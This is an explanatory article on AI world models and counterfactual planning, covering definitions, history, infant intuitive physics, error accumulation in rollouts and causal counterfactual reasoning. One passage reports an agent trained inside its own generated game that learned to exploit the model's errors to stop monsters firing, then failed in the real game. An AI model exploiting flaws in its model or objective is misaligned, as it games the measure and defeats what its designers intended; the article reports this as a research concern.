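# World models and counterfactual planning: what current AI systems can and cannot do

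## What are a world model and counterfactual planning?

A world model predicts how an environment will change when an agent, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software, acts in it. Counterfactual planning uses these predictions to compare courses of action, including ones the agent never takes. People do this routinely, such as when someone moving a full cup of coffee across a cluttered table slows down before reaching a cereal box because they can foresee that a sharp turn would spill the coffee. One of the main disputes in AI research is whether AI systems can do the same, and how much it matters if they can't.

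### A robot and a full cup

Suppose a robot arm has to carry that cup from the left side of the table to the right, with the cereal box in between.

The *state* is everything about the table at one moment that affects what happens next, including where the cup and the box are, how fast the cup is moving, how high the coffee stands and which way it is sloshing. An *action* is what the robot does in one step, such as the command it sends to its motors for the next tenth of a second. The *transition function*, P(next state | state, action), gives the probability of every possible next state, given the present state and the action. It uses probabilities because the same push can have different results. The coffee might stay in the cup 999 times in 1,000 after a gentle push and 990 times after a hard one. A world model is an approximation of this function, and in recent AI it is nearly always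 a neural network trained on data.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same pieces under their textbook name, the partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the robot receives only observations, such as camera images and force readings, and not the state itself. For example, a camera at table height can't see the coffee inside an opaque cup. The robot therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and revises it as observations arrive. Suppose it starts with even odds that the cup is full or half full. It lifts the cup a centimetre and gets a heavy reading, which full cups produce 90% of the time and half-full cups 30% of the time. The odds that the cup is full are now three to one, or a probability of 75%. The lift was worth making because it improved the robot's estimate,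 even though it brought the cup no closer to the far side of the table. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes the general point that an action can be valuable purely for what it reveals.

A camera image contains millions of numbers, and most of them describe details that are irrelevant to the coffee, such as the lettering on the cereal box or the light on the wall. Many world models therefore learn to compress their observations into an internal description, called a *latent state*, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

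The world model predicts the state a tenth of a second ahead. Feeding that predicted state back in with another action gives the state a tenth of a second later. A sequence of predicted states made this way is a *rollout*, and the number of steps that a plan or rollout covers is its *horizon*. A plan can fail if its horizon is too short. With a horizon of three steps, the robot plans only 0.3 seconds ahead, so no rollout reaches the box and going straight looks like the best route.

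*Planning* means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. Suppose the robot rolls out two routes. One swings the cup quickly over the box in 30 steps, with a 1% chance of a spill at each step. The other goes slowly around the box in 80 steps, with a 0.1% chance at each step. The quick route avoids a spill with probability 0.99³⁰, about 74%, and the slow one with probability 0.999⁸⁰, about 92%. The robot should go around, unless saving five seconds is worth about 18 extra spills in every hundred trips. Someone has to make that judgment, because the world model predicts only how likely a spill is, not how bad it would be.

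### Acting with and without a model

A robot can also carry the cup without a world model or counterfactual planning. A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps an agent's observations (and its goal) to an action. A robot that acts directly from a learned policy is *model-free*, while one that consults an explicit world model before it moves is *model-based*.

Model-free action is quick because there are no rollouts to compute, but it is less flexible when the task changes. If the robot is told to set the cup down on top of the cereal box, the transition function stays the same, because the new goal doesn't change how coffee sloshes. A model-based robot can keep its world model and score the rollouts differently, while a model-free robot needs a policy whose training has prepared it for the new goal.

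The two are less distinct than their names suggest. A policy that has practised on thousands of cups may have learned a lot about how coffee behaves without containing anything an engineer could identify as a world model. Zhu makes the more general point that to act well, a policy often has to capture something of how its environment works, even if only implicitly.

Three kinds of AI system come up often in this debate. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it can describe what a sharp turn does to a full cup. A video generator produces video from text, images or actions, and it can show the spill. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements, and it can direct a robot's attempt to carry the cup. None of these is designed as a world model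 in the narrow sense, an explicit P(next state | state, action). A video generator that takes actions as input comes close, but it predicts the next picture rather than the next state.

### Three questions that sound alike

A system can be good at predicting what will happen but bad at predicting what will happen if it takes a particular action. It can also be good at the second task but bad at working out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

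Suppose a factory has recordings of thousands of trips in which human operators steered a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The operators slowed down whenever the cup was full to the brim, so the slow trips in the recordings end in spills more often than the fast ones. A system that has learned to predict these recordings is right to expect a spill when it is shown a slow-moving cup. But a robot that sped up to avoid a spill would be making a mistake. Setting the speed from outside is an *intervention*. Planning requires predicting the effects of interventions, which can be the reverse of what the observed pattern suggests.

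Now suppose the robot took the quick route and spilled. Would the slow route have worked? The 92% from before is the answer for slow trips in general, but this trip had its own history. Perhaps a worn motor in the wrist jerked two seconds in. An unobserved influence like that is a *hidden disturbance*. If the motor jerks at that moment whatever the route, the slow trip might well have spilled too. If it jerks only under hard acceleration, the slow trip would almost certainly have stayed dry. Answering the question means inferring from the spill what was going on that day, holding it fixed, changing the route and nothing else, and working out the result. (Researchers in causal inference have formal definitions for each of these steps.)

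The phrase "counterfactual planning" therefore has a broad sense and a strict one. Broadly, it means comparing the outcomes of actions not taken, which every model-based planner does. The Shanghai team uses this sense when it describes a planner as a model that "evaluates counterfactual futures". Strictly, it means finding in hindsight what would have worked in a particular event. The two are nearly the same in chess, because the whole position is visible and anyone can go back to move 20 and try something else. They differ in the table example, where the planner may not know that the wrist motor is worn and can't replay the event.

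### From tide tables to neural networks

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating the outside world. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head, he wrote, can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide at a chosen place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but for Craik a model only has to work in the same way as the thing it imitates, in the respects under consideration. He added that any such model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from its original.

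Engineers developed the idea independently. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) notes that optimal control, the mathematics of steering machines, has used models that predict the next state from the current state and an action since the 1950s. Early AI research also used the term "world model", but with a different meaning. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a problem solver that searched for a sequence of operations leading from one "world model" to another in which it could prove that the goal held. Each of these world models was a collection of logical formulas describing one situation, which would now be called a state.

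The modern meaning took hold in neural network research around 1990. In that year, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a pair of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The world model learned to predict the consequences of the controller's actions, and the controller used those predictions to plan several steps ahead. Also in 1990, Thrun, Möller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* described a network that learned a world model by interacting with an unknown environment. They improved plans by running them through a chain of such models, and tried the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

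A later paper, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), did much to make the term as popular as it is now. It built an agent for a car-racing game out of a network that compressed each frame into a latent state, a second network that predicted the next latent state, and a tiny controller with 867 adjustable numbers. The game counts as solved at an average score of 900. The controller averaged 632 with the compressed frames alone and 906 when it also received the predictor's internal memory. The agent never planned or ran rollouts, so the gain came from what the predictor had learned rather than from a search over possible futures.

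In Ha and Schmidhuber's other experiment, an agent learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside a version of the game generated by its own world model. It then survived an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, above the pass mark of 750. This worked only because they had made the generated game noisier than the original. With the noise turned down, the agent lasted 2,086 steps in the generated game but only 193 in the real one, no better than random play, because it had learned to move in ways that stopped the generated monsters from firing. A planner or policy will exploit errors in its world model, and this remains a concern about the whole approach.

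Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper then proposed a design for autonomous machines centred on a world model. With the cup, the design would work roughly as follows. A perception module estimates the state of the table, and an actor module proposes a sequence of movements. The world model fills in what perception missed, such as the coffee level, and predicts where the movements lead. A cost module scores the result. The actor adjusts the sequence to minimise the predicted cost and sends the first movement to the motors, and then the cycle repeats. For the world model, LeCun favours a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the latent state of what comes next rather than its pixels. He acknowledges that almost all of the ideas had appeared before, and presents the paper as a way of fitting them together.

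### One name for several things

By 2026 people were using the term much more broadly. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". She says people apply it to a video generator that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames, a chatbot that makes up a game as the player goes along, and physics software that simulates combustion correctly. She sorts world models by their output. A renderer outputs pictures, a simulator outputs states, and a planner outputs actions. Vision-language-action models count as planners, so under this scheme even a policy is a kind of world model.

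The Shanghai team thinks it is a mistake to classify world models by their outputs. A single internal model could produce a picture of the cup, its position or a way to grasp it, depending on the request, and a list of outputs doesn't explain what that internal model is or how to build it. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world's state changes, built with finite computing resources. In an older disagreement over whether a world model is mainly for understanding the present or predicting the future, the team puts understanding first, because a system can generate plausible futures and still have the causes wrong. It would reserve the name for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how that state changes and make testable predictions. It notes that video generators like OpenAI's Sora do not all qualify in the strict sense that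 matters for making decisions.

Zhu goes the other way and counts any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, provided it supports understanding, prediction or decisions. There is a mathematical reason for being so generous. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far, a its next action and o′ the observation that follows. The probability of the two together splits into a product:

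P(a, o′ | h) = P(a | h) × P(o′ | h, a)

The first factor on the right is a policy, which predicts the next action from past actions and observations. The second acts as a world model, with observations in place of states. It predicts what the agent will observe next, given the same history and the action it takes. A network that learns to predict the whole stream of actions and observations has to learn something about both factors. Text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened afterwards, so Zhu suggests that language models may learn implicit world models from it, even if nobody set out to train one.

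Whether an AI system has a world model depends largely on the definition. Under Zhu's definition, it is hard to think of a capable AI system without one, so the only remaining question is how good the model is. LeCun's narrower definition requires the system to return the next state when given a state and an imagined action. A system can fail this test, so the narrower definition is better for finding out what AI lacks.

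### Who says that AI lacks this

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports on an April talk in which LeCun said that "almost none" of the agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions and doesn't just answer questions, can predict the outcome of what they do. He called this a very bad way to produce an action and possibly a dangerous one. LeCun has a commercial interest in this view as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that had recently raised over $1 billion to build world models. In slides from the same month, LeCun (2026) presents planning with a world model as the way AMI's agents work.

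Li's version is milder. She grants that language models have an extraordinary command of concepts and reasoning, but argues that they learn the statistical structure of text, while a world model learns the statistical structure of space and time. She also wrote in June 2026 that nearly all the impressive robot demonstrations of the previous two years involved short tasks in tightly constrained laboratory setups. She too has a stake, as the founder of World Labs, which sells world models. The company announced in September that it was joining the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, *Research & Insights*, 2026).

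Martin Hebert, a roboticist and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he says the task involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and that all of this is much more complex than predicting the next word.

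Different evidence would refute each of these claims, though people often treat them as one. Hebert is talking about hands and contact, and Li about space and physics. LeCun's "almost none" covers all agents, including those that only write code or book flights. If widely used software agents predict what their commands will do, that would count against his claim, even if they can't handle physical objects.

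## What would a rich model of the physical world need?

The robot with the coffee cup only had to model one cup, one table and one cereal box. A robot that could do any ordinary kitchen job would need a much richer world model, which would have to get at least eight things right.

### Eight requirements

The model has to keep track of objects the robot can't see. If the robot puts milk in the fridge and shuts the door, a model that loses track of the milk might lead the robot to buy more. Models that predict flat images are prone to losing objects that leave the picture, and *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) lists this among these models' basic limitations.

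Some physical properties, such as mass and friction, don't show up in any single image. A full milk carton looks the same as a nearly empty one, and a robot that lifts the nearly empty one with the force needed for a full one will hit the shelf above. Friction causes a similar problem when a glass is wet. To estimate these properties, a model has to use what the robot did and what happened next, such as how far the carton slid after a nudge. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives this as a reason to base predictions on past observations and actions, not just the latest image.

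Contact is difficult to model because tiny differences can have large effects. A plate stays on a counter if its centre of mass is a millimetre inside the edge, but falls to the floor if it is pushed two millimetres further out. A model that treats this change as gradual might predict a plate resting at a slant, half off the counter, which never happens.

The model also has to predict the effects of the robot's own actions, not just what usually happens next. In videos of a family kitchen, the fridge door nearly always opens shortly after someone walks up to it. A robot whose model had learned only this pattern would walk up to the fridge and wait for the door to open.

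The model's probabilities should be *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Suppose a robot has to move a pan of hot oil past a toddler. If the model puts the chance of a spill at 0.1% when it is really 5%, the robot will take a risk that most parents would refuse. If the model overestimates the chance of a spill, the robot may never move the pan.

Predictions have to stay accurate over long rollouts. A robot laying the table for eight might place 40 items. If its predicted positions drift by a few millimetres with each item, the plan will eventually put a plate on top of a glass.

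To cook dinner, a robot needs a model that predicts at several levels of detail. Rice needs 20 minutes, so it should go on before the fish, and the robot can plan that without predicting how hard to grip an egg. A model that predicted everything in steps of a tenth of a second would need 36,000 steps for an hour of cooking. A model that worked only in ten-minute steps could be used to plan when to add the eggs, but it would be too coarse to control the robot's grip and keep it from crushing them.

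The model also has to learn from little data, because every kitchen has something the robot's training didn't cover, like a drawer that sticks. A person works out how to open it after one or two tries, but a robot that needs a thousand will probably break the drawer.

### What infants expect

Adults meet most of these requirements to some degree, and psychologists have spent decades studying how early the abilities appear. Babies can't answer questions, so researchers often use the *violation-of-expectation* method. They show a baby one event that obeys a physical rule and one that breaks it, and measure how long the baby looks at each.

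In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) trace the method to an experiment that Baillargeon and colleagues ran in 1985. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its path. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the other it swung the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had just grown bored with that motion. The difference disappeared when the box stood out of the screen's way. Baillargeon later found the same effect in infants aged four and a half months, and in some aged three and a half months.

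Similar experiments deal with support and collisions. At four and a half months, infants looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed there. Infants of 11 months seemed to use one collision to judge others. After watching a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track, they looked longer when a small cylinder knocked the bug to the end than when a large one did. If the medium cylinder had sent the bug to the end, they looked equally long in both cases.

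Psychologists disagree about how much this proves. Paulus (2022) argues that the method relies on too many questionable assumptions and that the field should abandon it. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants and found that they looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. The responses to unexpected events and to visual novelty depended on different things, which is evidence against the common suspicion that babies just like whatever is visually new. For example, the response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants, while the response to visual novelty didn't change with age. The evidence on publication bias was mixed, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

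Nine-month-olds who have found an object in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another, as *Investigating the social environment of the A-not-B search task* (2019) notes. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) measured pupil size instead of looking time and found signs of expecting hidden objects in 18-month-olds but not in 10-month-olds. It seems that an infant can expect something strongly enough to find an event odd and still be unable to act on that expectation, so surprise is evidence that an infant can predict, but not that it can plan.

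People do stand out in learning from little data. Infants spend longer exploring an object that seemed to break a physical rule, and they remember it better, according to *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events* (2023). *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025) reports that adults and children aged four to six set aside rules as basic as the solidity of objects after seeing only a little counterevidence on a screen.

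### A physics engine in the head

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) turned Craik's idea of a small-scale model in the head into a testable theory in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works like the software that moves objects in a video game. The engine starts with a rough description of the scene and runs it forward in small steps, using approximately correct physics. It does this several times with slightly different starting positions, to allow for uncertainty about where things are.

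They showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate whether each would fall. A simulation that allowed for small errors in the blocks' positions and included a light tap had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with only 0.64 for exact physics. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable, and it fell in nearly all the noisy simulations. The simulation was also good at predicting which way people thought a tower would fall and how their ratings changed when some blocks were ten times heavier than others. The spread of people's answers suggested that each judgment drew on only three to seven simulations.

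Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, argue that the theory is both too weak and too strong. They consider it too weak because people can answer questions that simulation would answer slowly or not at all. A physics engine needs a complete description of the starting state, which people rarely have. People also sometimes don't need to simulate. In one experiment, obstacles sometimes forced a bouncing ball to reach one target before the other, and people saw this much earlier than a simulation model predicted.

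Davis and Marcus argue that the theory that people reason about physics by simulation is too strong, because people make systematic errors that an accurate simulation wouldn't. Suppose a wide glass and a narrow glass hold water to the same height. Which has to tilt further before it pours? Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 got it wrong. People are also very bad at drawing the path of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string. Davis and Marcus conclude that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics.

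In reply, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues suggest in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that many of these errors come from a mental system other than the physics engine. Diagrams and requests for explanations call for abstract, rule-based reasoning, while the engine handles realistic scenes. The pendulum example supports this, because people who draw the bob's path badly are much better at placing a bucket to catch the bob. Smith and colleagues also argue that the engine saves effort by leaving things out. People sometimes rate "ball A hits ball B and B ends up in the goal" as more likely than "B ends up in the goal", which can't be right because the first event includes the second. The mistake makes sense if people leave ball A out of the simulation until someone mentions it.

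A more recent result raises a problem for the original theory. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) ran nine experiments in which 313 people had to imagine how animated objects would keep moving. They did well with one object, but with two, their answers fitted a model that moves only one object at a time. Offering them money for correct answers made no difference, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). If this limit is general, it is hard to see how people could simulate ten blocks falling together.

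Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, explain how such a limited engine could still be useful. In their theory, people start with an almost empty mental picture and add an object only when the simulated motion gets close to it. To test this, they asked people which of five buckets a falling ball would land in, and then where the obstacles had been. People tended to remember the obstacles that the ball would have hit, even ones that didn't affect which bucket it landed in. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memories, compared with −0.65 for a rival theory in which people represent only what affects the outcome. The scenes were simple, though, with only one moving object and a handful of relevant obstacles.

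The theory that people have a game engine in their heads survives only in a much more modest form. People probably do simulate physical events, but only a few times and with a few objects. Davis and Marcus could still be right that most physical reasoning works some other way. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) points out that a general enough set of rules might do the same job as simulation.

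### How small errors add up

People can manage with such a crude model partly because they keep looking. A bit of algebra explains why that helps so much.

Let e(H) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after H steps. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step when it starts from the correct state. Let L be the factor by which the dynamics stretch differences, so that two states a distance d apart are at most L × d apart one step later, given the same action. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) At each step the old error stretches by up to L, and the model adds a new error of up to ε:

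e(k + 1) ≤ L × e(k) + ε

If the robot starts with a perfect view of the table, e(0) = 0. Then e(1) is at most ε, e(2) is at most ε(1 + L) and e(3) is at most ε(1 + L + L²). Adding up the series gives

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not exactly 1. If L = 1, the limit is simply H × ε. Asadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed how central this stretching factor is to errors over many steps.

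Suppose the model's error in the position of the cup is at most 0.01 cm per step, a tenth of a millimetre. With steps of a tenth of a second, the limits are:

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps (1 second) | After 50 steps (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 cm | 0.10 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.10 cm | 0.50 cm |
| 1.1 | 0.16 cm | 11.6 cm |

A marble in a bowl has an L below 1, because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. A pencil standing on its tip has an L above 1, as do many ordinary tasks. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L > 1 as the norm for handling objects with a lot of contact.

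Halving the model's one-step error ε extends the horizon by only about 0.7 seconds, because with L = 1.1 the accumulated error doubles about every seven steps once the rollout is long. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and real errors often partly cancel out. But it assumes that ε holds in every state the rollout reaches, which is optimistic because planners tend to exploit a model's errors.

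Looking again resets the error. If the robot checks the cup's position every ten steps, the limit never gets above 0.16 cm. *SJEPA* (2026) also includes a term for camera error, L^H × e(0). A measurement error of 0.02 cm grows to about 0.05 cm in ten steps, which brings the total to 0.21 cm, still far below 11.6 cm. But looking again can't help with a decision that the robot has to make in advance, such as whether to start carrying the cup at all.

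### How much detail does a planner need?

Abstraction can reduce the number of steps. Suppose the model predicts a whole second at a time, so that five jumps replace 50 steps. Each jump multiplies differences by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If each jump also adds an error of 0.05 cm, the limit after five seconds falls from 11.6 cm to about 3.7 cm. If each jump adds 0.16 cm, the same as ten small steps, the limit does not improve. *Beyond Myopic World Models* acknowledges that a distant endpoint can be harder to learn to predict directly. Still, *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a model that generates many future steps at once did 44% better than one-step models on a set of simulated movement tasks.

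Abstraction can also replace something unpredictable with something predictable. When a full cup hits the floor, tiny differences in the fall change where every drop lands, so a model that tracks drops has a very high L. But the floor ends up wet in every case. If the robot only needs to decide whether to fetch a cloth, it should predict whether the floor will be wet.

There is a strong case for leaving most things out of a model, because it can be wrong about most of the world and still be good for a particular task. Kelvin's tide predictor was useful to sailors even though it didn't model waves. A robot loading a dishwasher needs to represent the shapes of the plates but not the patterns on them.

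It is hard for a planner to know in advance what to ignore. The lettering on the cereal box has no effect on the coffee, but it matters when someone with a nut allergy asks for breakfast. Chen and colleagues point out that to work out exactly how much an object matters, a planner has to simulate the scene with that object included, which saves no computation. Their solution is to add objects along the way. This works as long as the planner can look back at the scene, but a robot planning tomorrow's dinner can't yet see what will be in the fridge.

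Machines may also have less reason than people to leave objects out of their models. When Chen and colleagues compared planning methods on computer-generated mazes, including every object worked best if memory was plentiful and computation was limited. Computers have far more working memory than people, although real kitchens contain far more objects than those mazes.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sensibly suggests that errors should stay bounded, calibrated and compatible with good decisions over the horizon the planner needs. How much detail this takes depends on the job. The dishwasher robot needs very little, but a robot meant to do whatever anyone asks needs access to the lettering on the cereal box, even if it leaves that out of nearly every rollout.

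## What does it take to answer "what would have happened"?

Suppose a robot takes the quick route and spills the coffee. Even a world model that predicts perfectly how often each route leads to a spill can be wrong about whether the slow route would have prevented this one.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association is about what tends to occur together. The other two came up in the spilled coffee example.

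The factory recordings show how much an association can differ from the effect of an intervention. Suppose half the cups are full to the brim and the rest are half full. Full cups spill on 10% of slow trips and 30% of fast ones, and half-full cups on 1% and 3%. If the factory made every trip slow, 5.5% would end in a spill, compared with 16.5% if it made every trip fast. But the operators go slowly with 90% of the full cups and only 10% of the half-full ones. Slow trips therefore look more dangerous in the recordings, where 9.1% of them end in a spill, compared with 5.7% of fast trips.

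A model can learn the effects of interventions from recordings alone if two main conditions hold, as Yang, Sun and Zhao explain in *WhatIf* (2026). Its input must include everything the operators based their choices on, and the recordings must include the actions in question. If the input includes how full each cup is, the model will learn that going slowly is safer for both kinds. The input can leave out factors that didn't influence the operators. For example, a worn motor that nobody knows about makes the predictions less certain but doesn't bias them. If the operators could feel the motor slipping and slowed down because of it, the recordings would be misleading again.

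Counterfactuals require a *structural causal model*, which describes how hidden circumstances and actions together produce an outcome. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the standard definition, which has four parts:

- background variables, which come from outside the model
- the variables that the model explains
- a mechanism for each of these, which sets its value from the other variables
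- a probability distribution over the background variables

All the chance is in the background variables. Once they have their values, the mechanisms determine everything else.

A structural causal model of the cup could have two background variables. On 8% of trips, someone bumps the table hard enough to spill the coffee on either route. On 20% of trips, independently of the bumps, the wrist motor is in a bad state and will jerk if the robot accelerates hard. The route and the spill are determined within the model. The mechanism for the spill is a rule that the coffee spills if someone bumps the table, or if the motor is in a bad state and the robot takes the quick route. The slow route then stays dry on 92% of trips and the quick route on 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, as in the original example.

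### Replaying one spill

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

*Abduction* means inferring the probable hidden circumstances from the observed outcome. The quick route spills on about 26% of trips, and someone bumps the table on 8%. Since a bump always causes a spill, the probability that someone bumped the table on this trip is 0.08 / 0.264, or about 30%. There is about a 70% chance that the motor alone caused the spill.

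*Action* means replacing the mechanism that chose the route with the instruction "go slowly", and changing nothing else.

*Prediction* means running the altered model with the updated probabilities. On the slow route, a spill happens only if someone bumps the table, so this trip would have had a 70% chance of staying dry. That is lower than the 92% for slow trips in general because the actual spill makes it more likely that someone bumped the table.

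Ordinary world models leave out abduction, even when their developers describe them as counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from self-driving. Suppose a car came out of a side street during a recorded drive, and an investigator asks what the camera would have shown if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives a video generator the new trajectory and the footage from before the car appeared. Nothing in that footage shows that a car is coming, so the generator may well produce an empty side street.

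Zhang and colleagues tested this on 186 cases in a driving simulator, which can replay the same traffic with a different action. On their scale, 0 means the model's video matches a version without the event, and 1 means it matches the true counterfactual. Two driving models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the similarity measure. The researchers then supplied the rest of the recording. Their method estimated the distance to everything in the footage, redrew the scene from the new camera position, and let the unchanged model fill in whatever the camera had never seen. The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

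Redrawing the scene accounted for nearly all of the gain, so the models had mainly been missing evidence about what happened. The test was also easy in that the models didn't have to predict how another driver would react, since it covered only the next second and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts.

### Same data, opposite answers

The three steps worked for the cup because the mechanism was known. In general, a system can't learn the mechanism by watching, however many trips it watches, and a very small example can prove this.

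Let U be a hidden number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent can take action a or action a′. In two possible worlds, A and B, action a produces the outcome U. Action a′ also produces U in world A, but it produces 1 − U in world B.

If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Each action therefore produces the same spread of outcomes in both worlds, and an agent that tries each action a billion times will collect the same kind of data in either. Now suppose the agent takes action a and gets 0.9. With action a′ it would have got 0.9 in world A and 0.1 in world B. The agent can't work out from its data which world it is in, because it has never seen the outcomes of both actions for the same U.

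*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses this example to introduce a more general impossibility result. Even a system that knows the exact probabilities of every outcome of every action can't always work out individual counterfactuals, and no amount of data or computing power can reduce its error below a certain minimum. If the agent in the example has no reason to favour either world, its best guess is 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. It would have made the same guess after any other outcome, so seeing the outcome didn't help.

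A generative model does not get around this. Such a model turns random noise into outcomes, so we could use it to infer which noise would have produced the observed outcome, then reuse that noise with the other action. But the answer would depend on how the model labels the noise, which is arbitrary. For example, a model can turn the noise value 0.9 into the outcome 0.9 under action a and into 0.1 under action a′, and still make perfect predictions for each action. The paper proves that anyone can relabel the noise separately for each action in this way without changing any prediction that data could test.

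The cup has the same problem. The 30% chance that the slow route would also have spilled came from the story about the bumped table. But it could be that nobody bumps the table, and the slow route spills only when a cat jumps up after a quick trip would have finished. If the cat's visits have nothing to do with the motor, that chance is just 8%. The success rates of 74% and 92% are compatible with any answer from 0% to 30%. This range is narrow enough to show that the slow route would probably have worked, but in other cases the range can be too wide to be useful.

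To get a single answer, a system needs information that isn't in the recordings. A simulator can provide it by replaying an event with a different action, and an engineer can provide it by knowing how the machine works. Otherwise the system has to assume something, for example that a trip that was unusually bumpy on one route would have been unusually bumpy on the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls such assumptions "structural commitments, not automatic consequences of scale".

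### The observed outcome plus a predicted difference

For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* argues, the laws of motion provide most of the missing information. It proposes a simple rule:

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

Suppose a world model predicts that thrust 3 will move a boat 3 m and thrust 5 will move it 5 m. The boat uses thrust 3 but moves only 2.2 m because of an unseen current. A simple rule for estimating what thrust 5 would have done is to add the difference between the two predictions to the observed distance, which gives 2.2 + (5 − 3) = 4.2 m. A standard world model would still predict 5 m, because it averages over all the currents the boat might have met. The rule needs no extra training, only two predictions from an existing model and a little arithmetic.

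If the current pushes the boat back 0.8 m whatever the thrust, the rule is exactly right. Real currents vary from place to place, so a boat that travels further will meet a slightly different one. Over a short time h, though, the new state is approximately

old state + h × (effect of the action) + h × (effect of the disturbance)

plus an error that shrinks with h². The two effects simply add up at first. They begin to interact only once the action has moved the boat to a place where the current is different, and that takes time. The paper proves that, when the steps are short enough, the rule leaves unexplained at most a fraction of the disturbance's variance that shrinks with h². Halving the step cuts this limit to about a quarter. No method with the same information can guarantee a better rate for all systems of this kind.

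The rule fails when the disturbance multiplies the action instead of adding to it. Suppose boat motors deliver 80% of the commanded thrust on average, but this boat's worn motor delivers 60%. The world model predicts 2.4 m for thrust 3 and 4 m for thrust 5. The boat moves 1.8 m at thrust 3, so the rule gives 1.8 + (4 − 2.4) = 3.4 m for thrust 5. The boat would actually have moved 60% of 5, or 3.0 m.

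In this case the rule is still better than the standard prediction of 4 m, but it does worse than the standard prediction for questions about going backwards. For thrust 5 in reverse, the rule gives 1.8 + (−4 − 2.4) = −4.6 m, while the standard prediction is −4 m and the truth is −3 m.

An engineer who knew that the motor was worn could scale the prediction instead. The boat went 75% as far as expected, so the engineer would predict 75% of 4 m, or 3 m, which is correct. But the boat would also have fallen 0.6 m short if the motor had been fine and a current had pushed it back, so one trip isn't enough to choose between the two calculations. Past records can help, because differences in wear spread the outcomes more at high thrust. But an equal spread doesn't prove that the rule is safe. In world B, both actions have the same spread, and the rule gives 0.9 when the correct answer is 0.1.

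Among the paper's other conditions, the world model has to be right about the effects of interventions, and it won't be if it learned from a skipper who could feel the current and steered against it. The two actions also can't differ in whether something makes contact. If the boat stops just short of a dock at thrust 3 but hits it at thrust 5, adding a difference between two averages won't give the right answer.

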